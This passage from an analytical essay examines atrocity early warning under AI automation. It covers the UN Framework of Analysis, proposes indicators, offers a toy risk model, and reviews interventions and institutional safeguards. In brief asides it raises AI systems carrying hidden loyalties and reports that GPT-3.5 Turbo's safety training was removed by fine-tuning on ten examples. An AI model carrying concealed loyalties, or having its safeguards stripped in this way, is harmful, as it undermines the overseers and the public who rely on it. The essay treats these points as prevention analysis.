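Analysts who do not want to wait for such data can look for changes that would make people easier to harm. The United Nations' 2014 Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes is a checklist for this purpose. It was not written with automated states in mind, but many of its warning signs concern what a government does to people rather than how many staff it needs to do it.

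### The United Nations framework

The framework lists 14 risk factors, which are conditions or events that make atrocities more likely.

| Crime | Risk factors |
|---|---|
| All atrocity crimes | Armed conflict or other instability; a record of serious violations; weak state structures; motives or incentives; capacity to commit atrocities; absence of mitigating factors; enabling circumstances or preparation; triggers |
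| Genocide | Tension between groups or discrimination against protected groups; signs of intent to destroy such a group |
| Crimes against humanity | Signs of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians; signs of a plan or policy to attack them |
| War crimes | Serious threats to people protected by the laws of war; serious threats to humanitarian or peacekeeping operations |

The framework lists several indicators for each risk factor, which are observable signs that the factor is present or growing. The indicators for weak state structures include courts that lack independence and security forces that civilians do not control. An analyst goes through the list for one country and notes which signs are present and whether they are getting worse. The framework has no weights and no threshold. More factors mean more risk, but a country can have several of them without an atrocity following,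 and a lack of information about a country does not show that it is safe.

In a podcast by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026), a research and advocacy group in New York, the Secretary-General's Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide, Chaloka Beyani, described how his office uses the list. His staff write advisory notes that set out the indicators, the risks and what to do about them. The Secretary-General may then pass a note to the Security Council, as has happened with Sudan and South Sudan. The office's older list, the *Analysis Framework* (OSAPG, 2010), covered only genocide and had eight unranked categories.

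### What the framework lacks on technology

In July 2022 the Stimson Center in Washington published *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes*, in which the Oxford researchers D'Alessandra and Gildea examined six of the framework's 14 risk factors. They found the framework still useful because the main motives for atrocities had not changed, but they thought it needed revising.

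For example, the framework's indicators of capacity cover personnel, weapons and money but leave out the ability to track and find victims, which surveillance technology has given the authorities in Xinjiang and Myanmar. Its evidence of genocidal intent comes from official documents, manifestos and media records, but Myanmar's military officers spread much of their propaganda through unofficial accounts. It mentions discriminatory security procedures, but software can also discriminate in housing and health care without anyone intending it. It does not cover autonomous weapons, which can make it unclear whom to prosecute for a war crime. It gives analysts little help in measuring its indicators. D'Alessandra and Gildea suggested adding guidance on how to do this, for example by tracking which governments invest in surveillance systems and spyware.

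D'Alessandra returned to the subject in *Early Warning in Atrocity Scenarios Must Account for the Effects of Technology*, published in Just Security in November 2024. She found that none of the 40 indicators for capacity, preparation, triggers and intergroup tension deals with technology. She also argued that a government's possession of a technology is weak evidence of danger, and that the absence or removal of laws against its misuse is at least as good a sign. She warned against "tech fetishism" and preferred to adjust the existing indicators rather than start again.

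Both publications treat technology mainly as a tool that helps human perpetrators recruit supporters and find victims. Neither considers a government that needs few supporters, or a population whose work has lost its value. The 2022 review calls the framework's focus on personnel and arms appropriate, and that focus has been appropriate in every case so far.

The United Nations has not revised the framework since 2014. Beyani said in June 2026 that his office might not seek a revision in the present political climate, because the Security Council had adopted the framework. The Secretary-General of the United Nations (2016) sent it to the Council and the General Assembly in January 2016, but sending it does not amount to adoption. Beyani's office treats it as a "living framework". In December 2025 experts discussed how to apply it to newer dangers such as climate change, and the office is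 preparing guidance notes, including one on gender-related hate speech that takes account of AI. The United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), a report by the Secretary-General, still recommends the 2014 indicators. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) describes an event on September 24, 2026, where governments and UN officials discussed AI and atrocity prevention, but it mentions no new indicators.

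### Which old indicators would still work

Any judgment about which indicators would survive automation is an inference.

Indicators that describe how a government treats people should carry over unchanged. A law that strips a minority of citizenship, or a rule that keeps its members out of hospitals, is equally dangerous whether a clerk or a computer applies it. Emergency powers with no end date, the dismissal of judges and the arrest of journalists would also remain bad signs. Roa El Hage (2025) reports in *HRC59* that Virginia Gamba, then acting Special Adviser, told the Human Rights Council in June 2025 that the absence of accountability is "itself an indicator of risk". These signs might matter even more in an automated state, because courts and newspapers would be among the few checks left once strikes and disobedient soldiers could no longer restrain the government.

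Other indicators would still be relevant but would need to be measured differently. Analysts can now judge a security force's strength by its budget and staff, but both could shrink as machines took over. A better measure would be how many people the force could watch or detain at once. The framework also lists sudden changes to the economy or the workforce as triggers, and these usually show up as unemployment. Because AI could also weaken workers who keep their jobs, analysts would need to track labor's share of income as well. Finally, the framework treats it as possible preparation for atrocities when a government restricts communication channels. D'Alessandra points out that the authorities may instead use those channels for mass surveillance. They would then have a reason to leave the channels open.

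Indicators that depend on large numbers of perpetrators are the most likely to fail. In January 1994 an informant told Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, that a militia had trained 1,700 men and hidden weapons in Kigali. The informant had been ordered to register the city's Tutsi, and he suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire's superiors did not let him act on the warning, but he received it because the plan needed many people and one of them talked. The need for many people also helps outsiders notice when militias recruit and stockpile weapons. A government with an automated force might only have to give new instructions to machines that already guarded its streets. A new militia would still be a warning sign in such a country, but observers could no longer take the absence of one as reassurance.

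### Proposed indicators

The indicators in the table are proposals that combine the framework's approach with the mechanisms that writers on AI describe. Nobody has tested whether they predict atrocities.

| Proposed indicator | What to measure | Why it might matter | Data source | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | Earnings from work as a share of national income | Those in power need people's work less | National accounts; International Labour Organization | Foreign companies book large profits in the country, as in Ireland |
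| Taxes on work | Share of state revenue from taxes on wages and payrolls | The state can fund itself without workers | OECD and IMF revenue statistics | The government switches to a sales tax, which workers still pay |
| Consent for armed force | Smallest number of people who must cooperate to control a large city | Fewer people can stop an order by refusing it | Defense budgets; procurement records; interviews with officers | A democracy buys drones to defend its borders |
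| Automated decisions without appeal | People who lose benefits or legal status this way each year, and how many can get a human to reverse the decision | Officials can exclude people without ever dealing with them | Registers of government software; court and ombudsman records | A faulty system that the courts soon correct |
| Control of the most capable AI | The largest owner's share of advanced computing power, and whether courts or parliament can restrain that owner | The owner needs fewer allies | Company filings; chip sales; inspections | One developer leads for a few months until its rivals catch up |
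| Freedom to strike and protest | Legal restrictions, and arrests of strikers and protesters | People can still make it costly to ignore them | International Trade Union Confederation; court records | Temporary limits on gatherings during an epidemic |
| Gaps between groups | Death rates, detentions and refused benefits for each group | Outsiders are likely to suffer first | Health and prison records; surveys | Better records reveal an old gap |

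No agency publishes a figure for the third indicator, so analysts would have to estimate it. Military planners commonly use a rule of thumb that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents, or 20,000 for a city of a million. If 20,000 robots replaced them, with one supervisor for every 50 robots and one mechanic for every 20, the force would need 400 supervisors and 1,000 mechanics. Those 1,400 people would be 7% of the original number. The supervisor and mechanic ratios are invented, and no robot can yet do a police officer's job. Even a good estimate would need careful interpretation, because 50 people whom the government could not quickly replace would be a stronger check on it than 1,400 whom it could replace within a day.

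The fourth indicator covers systems not usually thought of as weapons, such as the AI that governments use to administer rights and services. Beselga (2026) argues in *Beyond the Battlefield* that this AI deserves as much attention as military AI. A Dutch scandal shows the indicator's value and limits. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against applicants. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The indicator would have drawn attention to a serious injustice years earlier, but it would have been wrong to treat it as a sign of coming mass killing.

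The fifth indicator is probably the hardest to measure. Company filings can show who owns the data centers, but not what the owners' best systems can do or whom those systems obey.

### Two countries with equal automation

In two hypothetical countries, Arden and Brask, labor's share of income has fallen to 25%, taxes on work bring in 15% of state revenue, and 1,400 people with robots can control the capital city. Based on these three figures alone, the countries would seem equally dangerous.

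Arden and Brask are hypothetical countries. In Arden, a public fund owns most of the shares in five competing AI companies and pays every resident the same dividend. Judges can order the police robots switched off, and the government obeys the courts. In Brask, the president's family owns the only large AI company. The president dismisses judges who rule against him. Protests require a permit, and his officials never grant one.

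Suppose that in each country, software wrongly identifies 40,000 people in a former steel region as benefit cheats and stops their payments. In Arden they appeal, journalists find the error, and a court orders the ministry to repay them. In Brask they cannot appeal. Some of them block the road to a data center, the president calls them saboteurs, and robots seal off the region. Brask now has a group without rights that its ruler regards as a threat, a combination that preceded many mass killings. He may still find it easier to restore the payments, or he may just keep the region closed.

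A forecaster could represent this difference by adding a term to the usual logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂))

Here x₁ is 1 if the country is highly automated and x₂ is 1 if nobody can restrain its rulers. Otherwise they are 0. The last term matters only when both are 1. With invented weights of a = −5, b₁ = 0.2, b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 1, the formula gives these risks of mass killing:

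| | Rulers restrained | Rulers unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| High automation | 0.8% (Arden) | 5.7% (Brask) |

With these weights, automation adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk where courts bind the government and almost four points where they do not. The real size of b₃ is unknown.

Arden's own weakness is that its residents' dividends are expensive, and anyone who seized power could keep the money by canceling them. In the formal model of mass killing, such claims gave rulers a reason to kill. The dividends are therefore safe only while the courts that enforce them can also stop the robots. A president of Arden defying a court order should worry analysts more than another five-point fall in labor's share.

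### How to test the indicators

The Secretary-General's 2026 report compares early warning of atrocities with public health programs, which have reduced disease by spotting risks early. The comparison is encouraging, but researchers would have to test indicators for an AI transition indirectly, whereas epidemiologists can check a warning sign against thousands of patients.

Oil discoveries are one possibility. The timing of a large discovery is partly luck, so what happens afterward is better evidence of oil's effects than a comparison between oil states and other countries. The economists Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels found that giant discoveries raised the incidence of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, and by more in countries with conflict or coups in the previous decade. This supports the idea that combinations of risk factors matter. But Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui,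 who also used data on discoveries, found no robust link between oil wealth and civil war.

To test the proposed indicators, researchers could record how each country funded its government, and how free its courts and unions were, before it found oil. They could then check whether people fared worse afterward where the government already faced few restraints. Mass killings are too rare for this test, so researchers would have to count outcomes such as mass detention or loss of citizenship. The test could not cover the indicator for armed force, because oil states still needed soldiers.

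The Mississippi Delta is a closer parallel to automation. In the 1950s and 1960s, machines took over most of the cotton picking there, and landowners no longer needed many of the Black workers who had done it. Nearly all of those workers were also shut out of voting. In 1962, after activists began registering Black voters in Leflore County, county officials stopped distributing federal surplus food to about 22,000 people, most of them Black. They resumed the program the next year under pressure from Washington. Several of the proposed indicators would have given a warning there, and serious harm did follow, though it was deliberate neglect rather than mass killing. Many people also left for northern cities that still needed workers, which might not be possible if AI reduced the demand for labor everywhere. One county is weak evidence, but historians could examine other places where machines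 displaced a group without political rights.

Researchers could use expert forecasts to test the indicators within a few years. They might give the indicators to half of the forecasters and only the existing country rankings to the others, then ask both groups questions such as whether a particular government will abolish appeals against automated benefit decisions by the end of 2028. The usual score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who answered 20% would score 0.04 if the government kept appeals and 0.64 if it abolished them. Comparing the two groups' scores on a few hundred questions might show whether the indicators helped.

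Forecasts about the distant future are much harder to use. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. Months of debate changed few minds, and the forecasts can't be checked any time soon.

Analysts could also track particular groups. If the reasoning behind the indicators is correct, prisoners, migrants and people who live on benefits should suffer before citizens with jobs do. Rising death rates in prisons, or a jump in the number of migrants refused residence by software, would be early evidence for that reasoning. If the indicators worsened for ten years and no such group was worse off, analysts should conclude that the indicators do not work. They would have to set the thresholds in advance, because it is easy to find some group that is doing badly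 and count it as confirmation. Governments could also manipulate a measure they knew about, for instance by keeping thousands of soldiers on the payroll when those soldiers no longer had any part in operating the weapons.

### Raising the alarm too early or too late

Someone who called mass unemployment the beginning of genocide would be wrong about the law, and people would probably be less willing to listen to their next warning. D'Alessandra and Gildea warn that false positives can do harm and that research findings can worsen tensions between groups. A government could also use an exaggerated accusation as an excuse to expel the people monitoring it.

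The United Nations is cautious for similar reasons. Under the rules for his post, Beyani should rarely speak in public, to give the Secretary-General time to act. He says even the title of his office is threatening, because any government he names will ask whether he really means it is at risk of genocide. His office gives warnings but does not decide whether a genocide has taken place.

Waiting for certainty can be far worse. From about April 1994, Oxfam staff in Rwanda asked headquarters whether they could call the killings genocide. Beyani, then on Oxfam's board, examined their evidence and agreed, and Oxfam became one of the first organizations to use the word. The American government avoided the word for weeks. By the time the secretary of state accepted it in June, most of the victims were dead.

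A situation that has been stable for years can also change quickly. Beyani says that armed groups in Sudan's Darfur region had long tried to contain the African population in camps. Their aim changed to extermination with the siege of El Fasher, a city that the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces captured in October 2025. Anyone who had treated confinement as a settled, less serious outcome would have been unprepared.

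In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, even if it is not certain that genocide will occur.

Analysts can avoid some of this dilemma by reporting the harm that is already happening. They might report, for example, that "the ministry has stopped paying 40,000 people, and they cannot appeal." Others can check that claim, and the payments should resume whether or not anyone is planning something worse. Calling the situation genocide is a separate claim that requires evidence of intent to destroy a protected group.

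## Interventions and the evidence that they work

Researchers know more about where mass killing is likely than about how to stop it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reviewed nearly 400 research reports on ways for outsiders to prevent atrocities, from mediation to sanctions, and found mixed results for every tool. Tools tend to work better when the outsiders are strongly committed, coordinate, use several tools at once and favor no group. Solomon's *Distilling the Atrocity Prevention Literature* adds that few studies examine whether a tool works differently in peacetime, or against a government instead of rebels. These gaps matter for AI because the danger might come from a powerful government at peace.

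### Foreign armies

Several mass killings ended when an army defeated the killers. India's invasion of East Pakistan in December 1971 stopped the massacres of Bengalis, Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in January 1979, and a Tutsi-led rebel army ended the Rwandan genocide by winning the civil war. India and Vietnam had their own reasons to invade. All three armies came from the country itself or a neighboring one, which fits what the World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* found, that local and regional actors matter most.

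In 2005, the political scientist Matthew Krain tested statistically whether foreign military intervention changed the number of deaths in genocides and politicides, using every case under way between 1955 and 1997. Only interventions that openly challenged the perpetrators seemed to reduce the killing, according to the press release quoted in the Coalition for Darfur's *Genocide and Statistics* (2005). Impartial interventions made no clear difference. Krain also found no general tendency for interventions against the perpetrators to make things worse for the victims.

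Kathman and Wood, in *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill*, partly disagree. Using data for 1955 to 2005, they found that intervention increases the killing at first, because perpetrators do not yet believe that the outsiders will stay long enough to stop them. Over a longer period, impartial interventions reduced the killing most. Both studies rely on a few dozen very different cases, so neither settles whether outsiders should take sides. A short or halfhearted intervention looks like the worst choice under either study's findings. If automated forces could kill faster than human ones, the early increase would also be deadlier, though this is an inference.

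### Peacekeepers

*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compares the number of UN personnel in African conflicts with the number of civilians killed, month by month, from 1991 to 2008. Civilian deaths fell as the UN sent more troops and police. In the paper's model, a typical conflict has about 106 civilian killings a month with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000.

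The effect in these figures appears enormous, but the result may be fragile. *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* reports that another researcher, Kocher, found little evidence in the same data that peacekeeping had affected the violence. The wider literature also offers little direct evidence. Only nine of the 129 reports in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Peace Operations* review measured effects on mass atrocities.

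Peacekeepers also do less to stop governments from attacking civilians than they do to stop rebels. Prins notes in *Armed peacekeepers really do protect civilians* that peacekeepers move toward areas where rebels attack civilians but do not react the same way when government troops do. A mission needs the host government's consent, which its commanders risk losing if they confront the army.

### Sanctions, publicity and trials

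Sanctions have a poor record against mass killing. Krain tested them on the genocides and politicides of 1976 to 2008 and found no effect on severity. Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman also found them ineffective, according to a summary in Peace Science Digest, and found that the effects of military intervention and public condemnation depended on the type of atrocity. However, a paper from the Kroc Institute, a peace research center, argues that financial sanctions followed by strictly enforced arms embargoes have done the most to limit abuses. It cites the $36 billion in Libyan assets that governments froze within a week in 2011. That money could no longer pay for mercenaries, but NATO began bombing Libya soon afterward, so the effect of the freeze alone is unclear.

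Public condemnation, or "naming and shaming", costs much less. *J'Accuse!* (Krain 2012) found that criticism from Amnesty International, the Western media and the UN Commission on Human Rights significantly reduced the severity of ongoing genocides and politicides. However, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes* reviewed 19 reports, only two of which studied mass atrocities, and found mixed results overall. It found moderate evidence that criticism works better when it comes from an international organization.

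Prosecutors hope to deter killers by making punishment likely. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Prosecutions* review covers 70 reports, 41 of them on mass atrocities, and again finds mixed effects. The museum's *Case Illustrations* reports that violence in Darfur continued throughout Omar al-Bashir's presidency despite an International Criminal Court investigation. The court could not arrest him itself, and South Africa let him visit despite its arrest warrant. The court convicted its first Darfur suspect in October 2025, 20 years after it opened the investigation, and the threat of such distant punishment probably deters few people.

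### Why simple comparisons mislead

Hospital patients die more often than people at home, mainly because they are sicker to begin with. Intervention studies face the same selection effect, because outsiders choose where to act. Suppose there are 50 mild crises and 50 severe ones, and that without peacekeepers, 10% of the mild ones and 60% of the severe ones lead to mass killing. If peacekeepers halve the risk wherever they go, but the UN sends most of them to severe crises, mass killing could still be more common in the crises with peacekeepers than in those without.

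| | Mild crises | Severe crises | Expected mass killings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With peacekeepers | 10 | 40 | 12.5 | 25% |
| Without peacekeepers | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20% |

Comparing only the final column makes peacekeepers appear to increase the risk of mass killing, because it ignores how severe each crisis was. Researchers can correct for severity if they can measure it, but they rarely know everything that the governments sending the troops knew.

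The error can also make interventions look more effective than they are. Outsiders often act when killing is at its worst, and the killing may then decline because the victims have fled or died. De Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic (2012) question the common assumption that attacks on civilians will grow into genocide unless outsiders stop them. Where that assumption is wrong, an intervention may get credit for an ending that would have come anyway. Governments also avoid confronting strong perpetrators, so most of the evidence comes from weak states.

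### Can the hope of rescue cause a massacre?

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that humanitarian intervention creates moral hazard, much as fire insurance may lead people to take less care to prevent fires. A weak group that expects foreign help may start a rebellion it could not win alone. The government then retaliates against the group's civilians, and help comes too late or not at all.

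Kuperman's main cases are Bosnia and Kosovo, where he interviewed former leaders about their decisions. Kosovo's Albanians mostly resisted Serbian rule peacefully until the late 1990s, when the Kosovo Liberation Army began attacking police and officials. Some of its leaders expected Serbian reprisals to bring in NATO. NATO did intervene in March 1999, but Serbian forces killed thousands of Albanians and drove about 850,000 out of the province before withdrawing. Kuperman argues that outsiders should refuse to help armed rebels unless a government's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and should reward peaceful movements instead.

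Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams reply that if he were right, rebellions and atrocities should have become more common as governments accepted a responsibility to protect civilians. They found no such increase. Foreign rescue is also so rare that few rebels could reasonably expect it. In a formal model by Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus, the prospect of intervention can reduce atrocities, but it can also make war more likely, especially if the intervener favors the rebels. Kosovo shows that moral hazard can happen, but the wider evidence suggests that it is not a general cause of mass killing.

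It would probably matter less in a state that led the world in AI, because nobody there would expect a foreign army to come.

### Peaceful and armed uprisings

Opponents of a government can affect their own risk of mass killing. Evan Perkoski and Erica Chenoweth compared popular uprisings between 1955 and 2013 and found that mass killing occurred in 23% of the nonviolent ones and 68% of the violent ones. It was also generally less common in uprisings that had no foreign support and in those that won over members of the armed forces.

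Selection effects weaken this evidence too, since people are more likely to take up arms against a government that is already killing them. But the gap is large and is consistent with the finding that guerrilla wars are especially dangerous. This evidence gives people who lose their jobs to AI a reason to organize without weapons, which would also give hardliners less excuse to treat them as an enemy.

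A crowd can persuade soldiers to change sides, but it could not persuade machines that obeyed only the ruler. Automating the armed forces might therefore make peaceful protest more dangerous than it is now, even if it remained safer than rebellion.

### When the dangerous state leads in AI

Most of these tools require an outsider strong enough to hurt the perpetrator. No study has tested them against a state with a large lead in AI, so any judgment about that case is an inference. China's treatment of the Uyghurs gives some idea of the difficulty. In March 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on a few Chinese officials, and China imposed sanctions in return. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN human rights office's report on Xinjiang.

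The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, can also veto any Security Council decision to send troops or impose sanctions. Practitioners interviewed by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum said that disagreement among the major powers already makes it hard to authorize new peacekeeping missions.

Outsiders might have more leverage over computer chips. Factories in Taiwan make the majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A cutoff would slow a government's plans for next year, but the chips already in its data centers would keep working. If the government feared falling behind a rival, the cutoff might also make it more suspicious of people at home.

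Refuge can save people without anyone defeating the perpetrator. In October 1943, Danes ferried more than 7,000 Jews to neutral Sweden, which let them stay, and over 90% of Denmark's Jews escaped deportation. In the formal model of mass killing, expelling a group ends its claims as completely as killing its members does, so a country that opens its border gives rulers an alternative to massacre. Opening the border may also make ethnic cleansing easier, and it would not help people whose own government could seal its borders to keep them in.

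All of this makes domestic restraints more important, and they need to be in place before a crisis begins. 80,000 Hours points out that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Any assessment of a proposed measure should therefore consider who could cancel it.

### Shares, payments and taxes

If AI takes over most work, governments could give everyone shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund. The dividends would replace some lost wages, and shares with voting rights would also give people some control.

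Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. It is harder for a government to cut shares that people own individually, but the owners can lose them more easily. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and financiers ended up with most of the control over the companies.

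Property can also make its owners a target if they lack political power. Ugandans of Asian descent owned much of their country's business in 1972, when the dictator Idi Amin ordered tens of thousands of them to leave within 90 days and took what they left behind.

A basic income would pay everyone a regular sum without conditions. Trials have measured how such payments affect people's health and work, but they cannot show whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed. Iran is a more useful test. In late 2010 its government began paying almost every citizen about $45 a month to make up for higher fuel and food prices. It did not raise the payments with inflation, and they soon lost most of their value. The payments did not protect Iranians from violence either. In November 2019 security forces killed hundreds of people protesting against another rise in fuel prices.

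In the formal model, guaranteeing people a share of national income can also give rulers a reason to kill them. Suppose that in the model's example country of 100 people, AI has cut each person's output from 1 to 0.1 while rents are still 50, so annual income is 60. The law entitles each of the 40 people without power to half of an equal share, which comes to 12 a year for the group. Their output is worth 3.8 a year to the rulers, so the rulers would gain 8.2 a year by killing them. If the rulers could cancel the payments instead, they would save all 12 and have no reason to kill.

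Modest limits on violence could remove this incentive. Killing is worth 1,124 to the rulers over the whole future, and paying a basic income is worth 960. If a massacre carried more than about a 15% chance that they would lose power and everything with it, paying would be the better choice for them. In this example, a basic income needs courts, rival politicians or disobedient soldiers to protect it, but their protection can be imperfect.

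Governments would also need to maintain their revenue as AI replaced taxpaying workers, so *Position* proposes token taxes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens their systems process. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government ten cents. The cloud provider running the model would check the company's count from the outside. If that check failed, the provider would apply an average rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the system.

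The case for such a tax starts from a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income to about 17% when it receives 80%. Governments would then need another source of money.

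*Position* proposes collecting the token tax where customers use AI, so that countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. But the tax would exempt AI that one business sells to another, so it might miss much of the automation inside firms. People could also avoid it by running models on their own computers, and powerful AI states could block it. Even a successful token tax would not restore people's leverage, because the state would still get its money from machines. The tax might help a little because it falls on consumers' purchases, so the government would earn more when ordinary people had money to spend.

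### The example of durable welfare states

The history of pensions is the best argument that people who receive public payments can protect them. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed cuts to Social Security, the American public pension system, and the Senate rejected them by 96 votes to none. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security had helped make older Americans unusually active in politics, and that the effect was largest among those with low incomes. A basic income might likewise give millions of people a reason and the means to organize to defend it.

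But pensioners defended their payments by voting, and officials obeyed the results. When other people gain more leverage over a government than its voters have, even a long-established system can be cut back. Greece repeatedly cut its pensions after 2010 under the terms of foreign rescue loans, despite mass protests and several elections. Rich democracies could probably introduce a basic income safely now, but one introduced after power had become concentrated would depend on the goodwill of whoever held that power.

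### AI systems and people that can refuse

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", systems trained to refuse illegal orders, including orders from governments. Such systems would restore some of the protection people lose when machines replace soldiers and officials who could say no.

Armies already ask human soldiers to refuse some orders. On October 29, 1956, Israeli border police received orders to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, which many of them had not heard about because they were at work. In Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 people, but officers with the same orders in other villages let people go home. An Israeli court later ruled that soldiers must refuse an order that is manifestly illegal. If every unit had used the same AI system, it would probably have made the same decision in every village, which could have prevented the massacre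 or spread it to the other villages.

Law-following AI also protects people only if the laws are good. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which stripped German Jews of their citizenship, were valid under the Nazi legal system. Developers could base the rule on the international ban on genocide, but somebody would still have to decide when the ban applied. Whoever controls a system can retrain it. In 2023 researchers removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Some people would object on principle to AI refusing government orders, because a system that mistakenly overruled an elected government in an emergency could do harm.

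Requiring several people to approve dangerous uses of an AI system would make it harder to retrain or misuse. The United States requires two people to carry out many tasks involving nuclear weapons, so that no single officer can misuse one. But the president can order a nuclear strike alone, so the rule does not protect the country from its leader. To restrain a leader, the AI system would have to be unable to act without a second approval from someone he could not dismiss, such as a judge. That could cause dangerous delays in a war, so governments would probably demand exceptions.

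People who refuse to take part, or who report what they have seen, also need protection. The informant who warned UN peacekeepers in Rwanda in January 1994 asked for protection for his family, but the UN did not provide it and he broke off contact. Legal protection and a safe place to go might have kept him in contact. But protection alone does not make people refuse. Most of the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot even though they could decline without severe punishment. Automation would also leave fewer people who knew enough to report anything, so tamper-proof records of the orders given to AI systems would become more useful.

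### Keeping others strong enough to resist

Davidson and his coauthors recommend giving several institutions access to the most capable AI systems, so that no single group can outthink the rest. A parliament might use these systems to check a ministry's plans, and an opposition party might use them to look for hidden loyalties in military software. The US Congress did something comparable in 1974, when it created its own budget office during a dispute with President Nixon and stopped relying on the White House for figures.

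Equal access to a model does not give people equal power. A government that could run a million copies would still have an advantage over a court that could run a hundred, and good advice cannot stop an armed robot. If every institution used the same model, they would all share any loyalty hidden in it. Wider access could also give criminals dangerous abilities.

Limits on autonomous weapons and automated policing would keep human consent necessary for violence. In late 2022 San Francisco's governing board voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The board changed course quickly because voters could still punish it. The European Union's AI Act restricts some police uses of AI, such as live facial recognition in public places, but it exempts military and national security systems, where the danger of a takeover is greatest.

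The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines suggests how an international limit on autonomous weapons might fare. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. Governments may likewise abandon limits on autonomous weapons when they feel threatened. A ban on using such weapons inside the country might last longer, since no state needs to use them at home to deter an invader, although the robots that deter invaders can often be used at home too.

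### What a national prevention system would contain

Britain has no national strategy for preventing atrocities, no minister responsible for it and no clearly identified budget, according to the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes' *Report* of October 2026. The group wants the government to name a minister, publish its funding and create an independent expert body by law to assess risks and advise the government and Parliament. The 22 recommendations also include clear rules for choosing which situations to assess and wider powers for British courts to prosecute foreigners, according to *Atrocity crimes review report urges UK to take a diplomatic lead* (Carolino, 2026).

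In the system Kennedy proposes, an embassy's warning would reach senior ministers by a fixed route. Departments would then review arms licenses, visas, frozen assets and trade, and record how the warning affected their decisions. She thinks AI could help detect sudden changes in hate speech or forced movement, as long as people check its results and listen to those at risk.

Better procedures may not produce action. Pramendorfer (2026) told the inquiry in *Written submission for the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes* that acting on warnings is a political choice that Britain too often puts off. The government's response so far supports her view. UK Parliament's *Crimes against Humanity* (2026) records that on December 3 the Foreign Office was still reviewing the proposals and would later consider "what further action, if any, may be appropriate". The Foreign Office has also closed its unit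 on international humanitarian law, and IBAHRI, a lawyers' human rights institute, expects the closure to damage prevention work for decades.

The United States built a more formal system and then took much of it apart. President Obama created an interagency board for preventing atrocities in 2012, and the Elie Wiesel Act of 2019 called for a government-wide strategy. The Act alone could not preserve the staff needed to carry it out, and in 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the country's foreign aid agency, and abolished the State Department bureau that had coordinated much of the work.

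### Who would have to act on an AI-related warning

Atrocity prevention offices mostly watch other countries, but many early signs of danger from AI would appear at home, in tax records, benefit offices and company laboratories. The division of responsibilities below is a proposal.

| Warning | Who might notice first | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes people's legal status or benefits without appeal | Lawyers, journalists and the ombudsman | Courts and parliament |
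| Police or military robots answer to one official | Auditors, officers and the supplier's engineers | Parliament, by withholding money; commanders, by refusing delivery |
| Tests suggest a hidden loyalty in a widely used AI system | Company staff and government testers | Regulators and every institution that uses the system |
| A foreign AI power confines a minority | Embassies, exiles and satellite analysts | Countries that supply its chips, and neighbors that can admit refugees |

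In most countries, nobody has the job of combining these warnings. A finance ministry might notice that the state no longer relied on taxes from workers, and a defense committee might learn that the army needed fewer soldiers, without either seeing what the two changes meant together. An independent body like the one proposed for Britain could consider both changes together if the law allowed it to examine its own country.

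A body set up to warn of mass disempowerment through AI would need to report to parliament and the public as well as to ministers, because the government receiving the warning might be the source of the danger. It would also need secure funding and members whom the head of government could not dismiss. Even then, it could only warn. Judges, legislators, officers and engineers would have to act while they could still refuse orders or withhold money.
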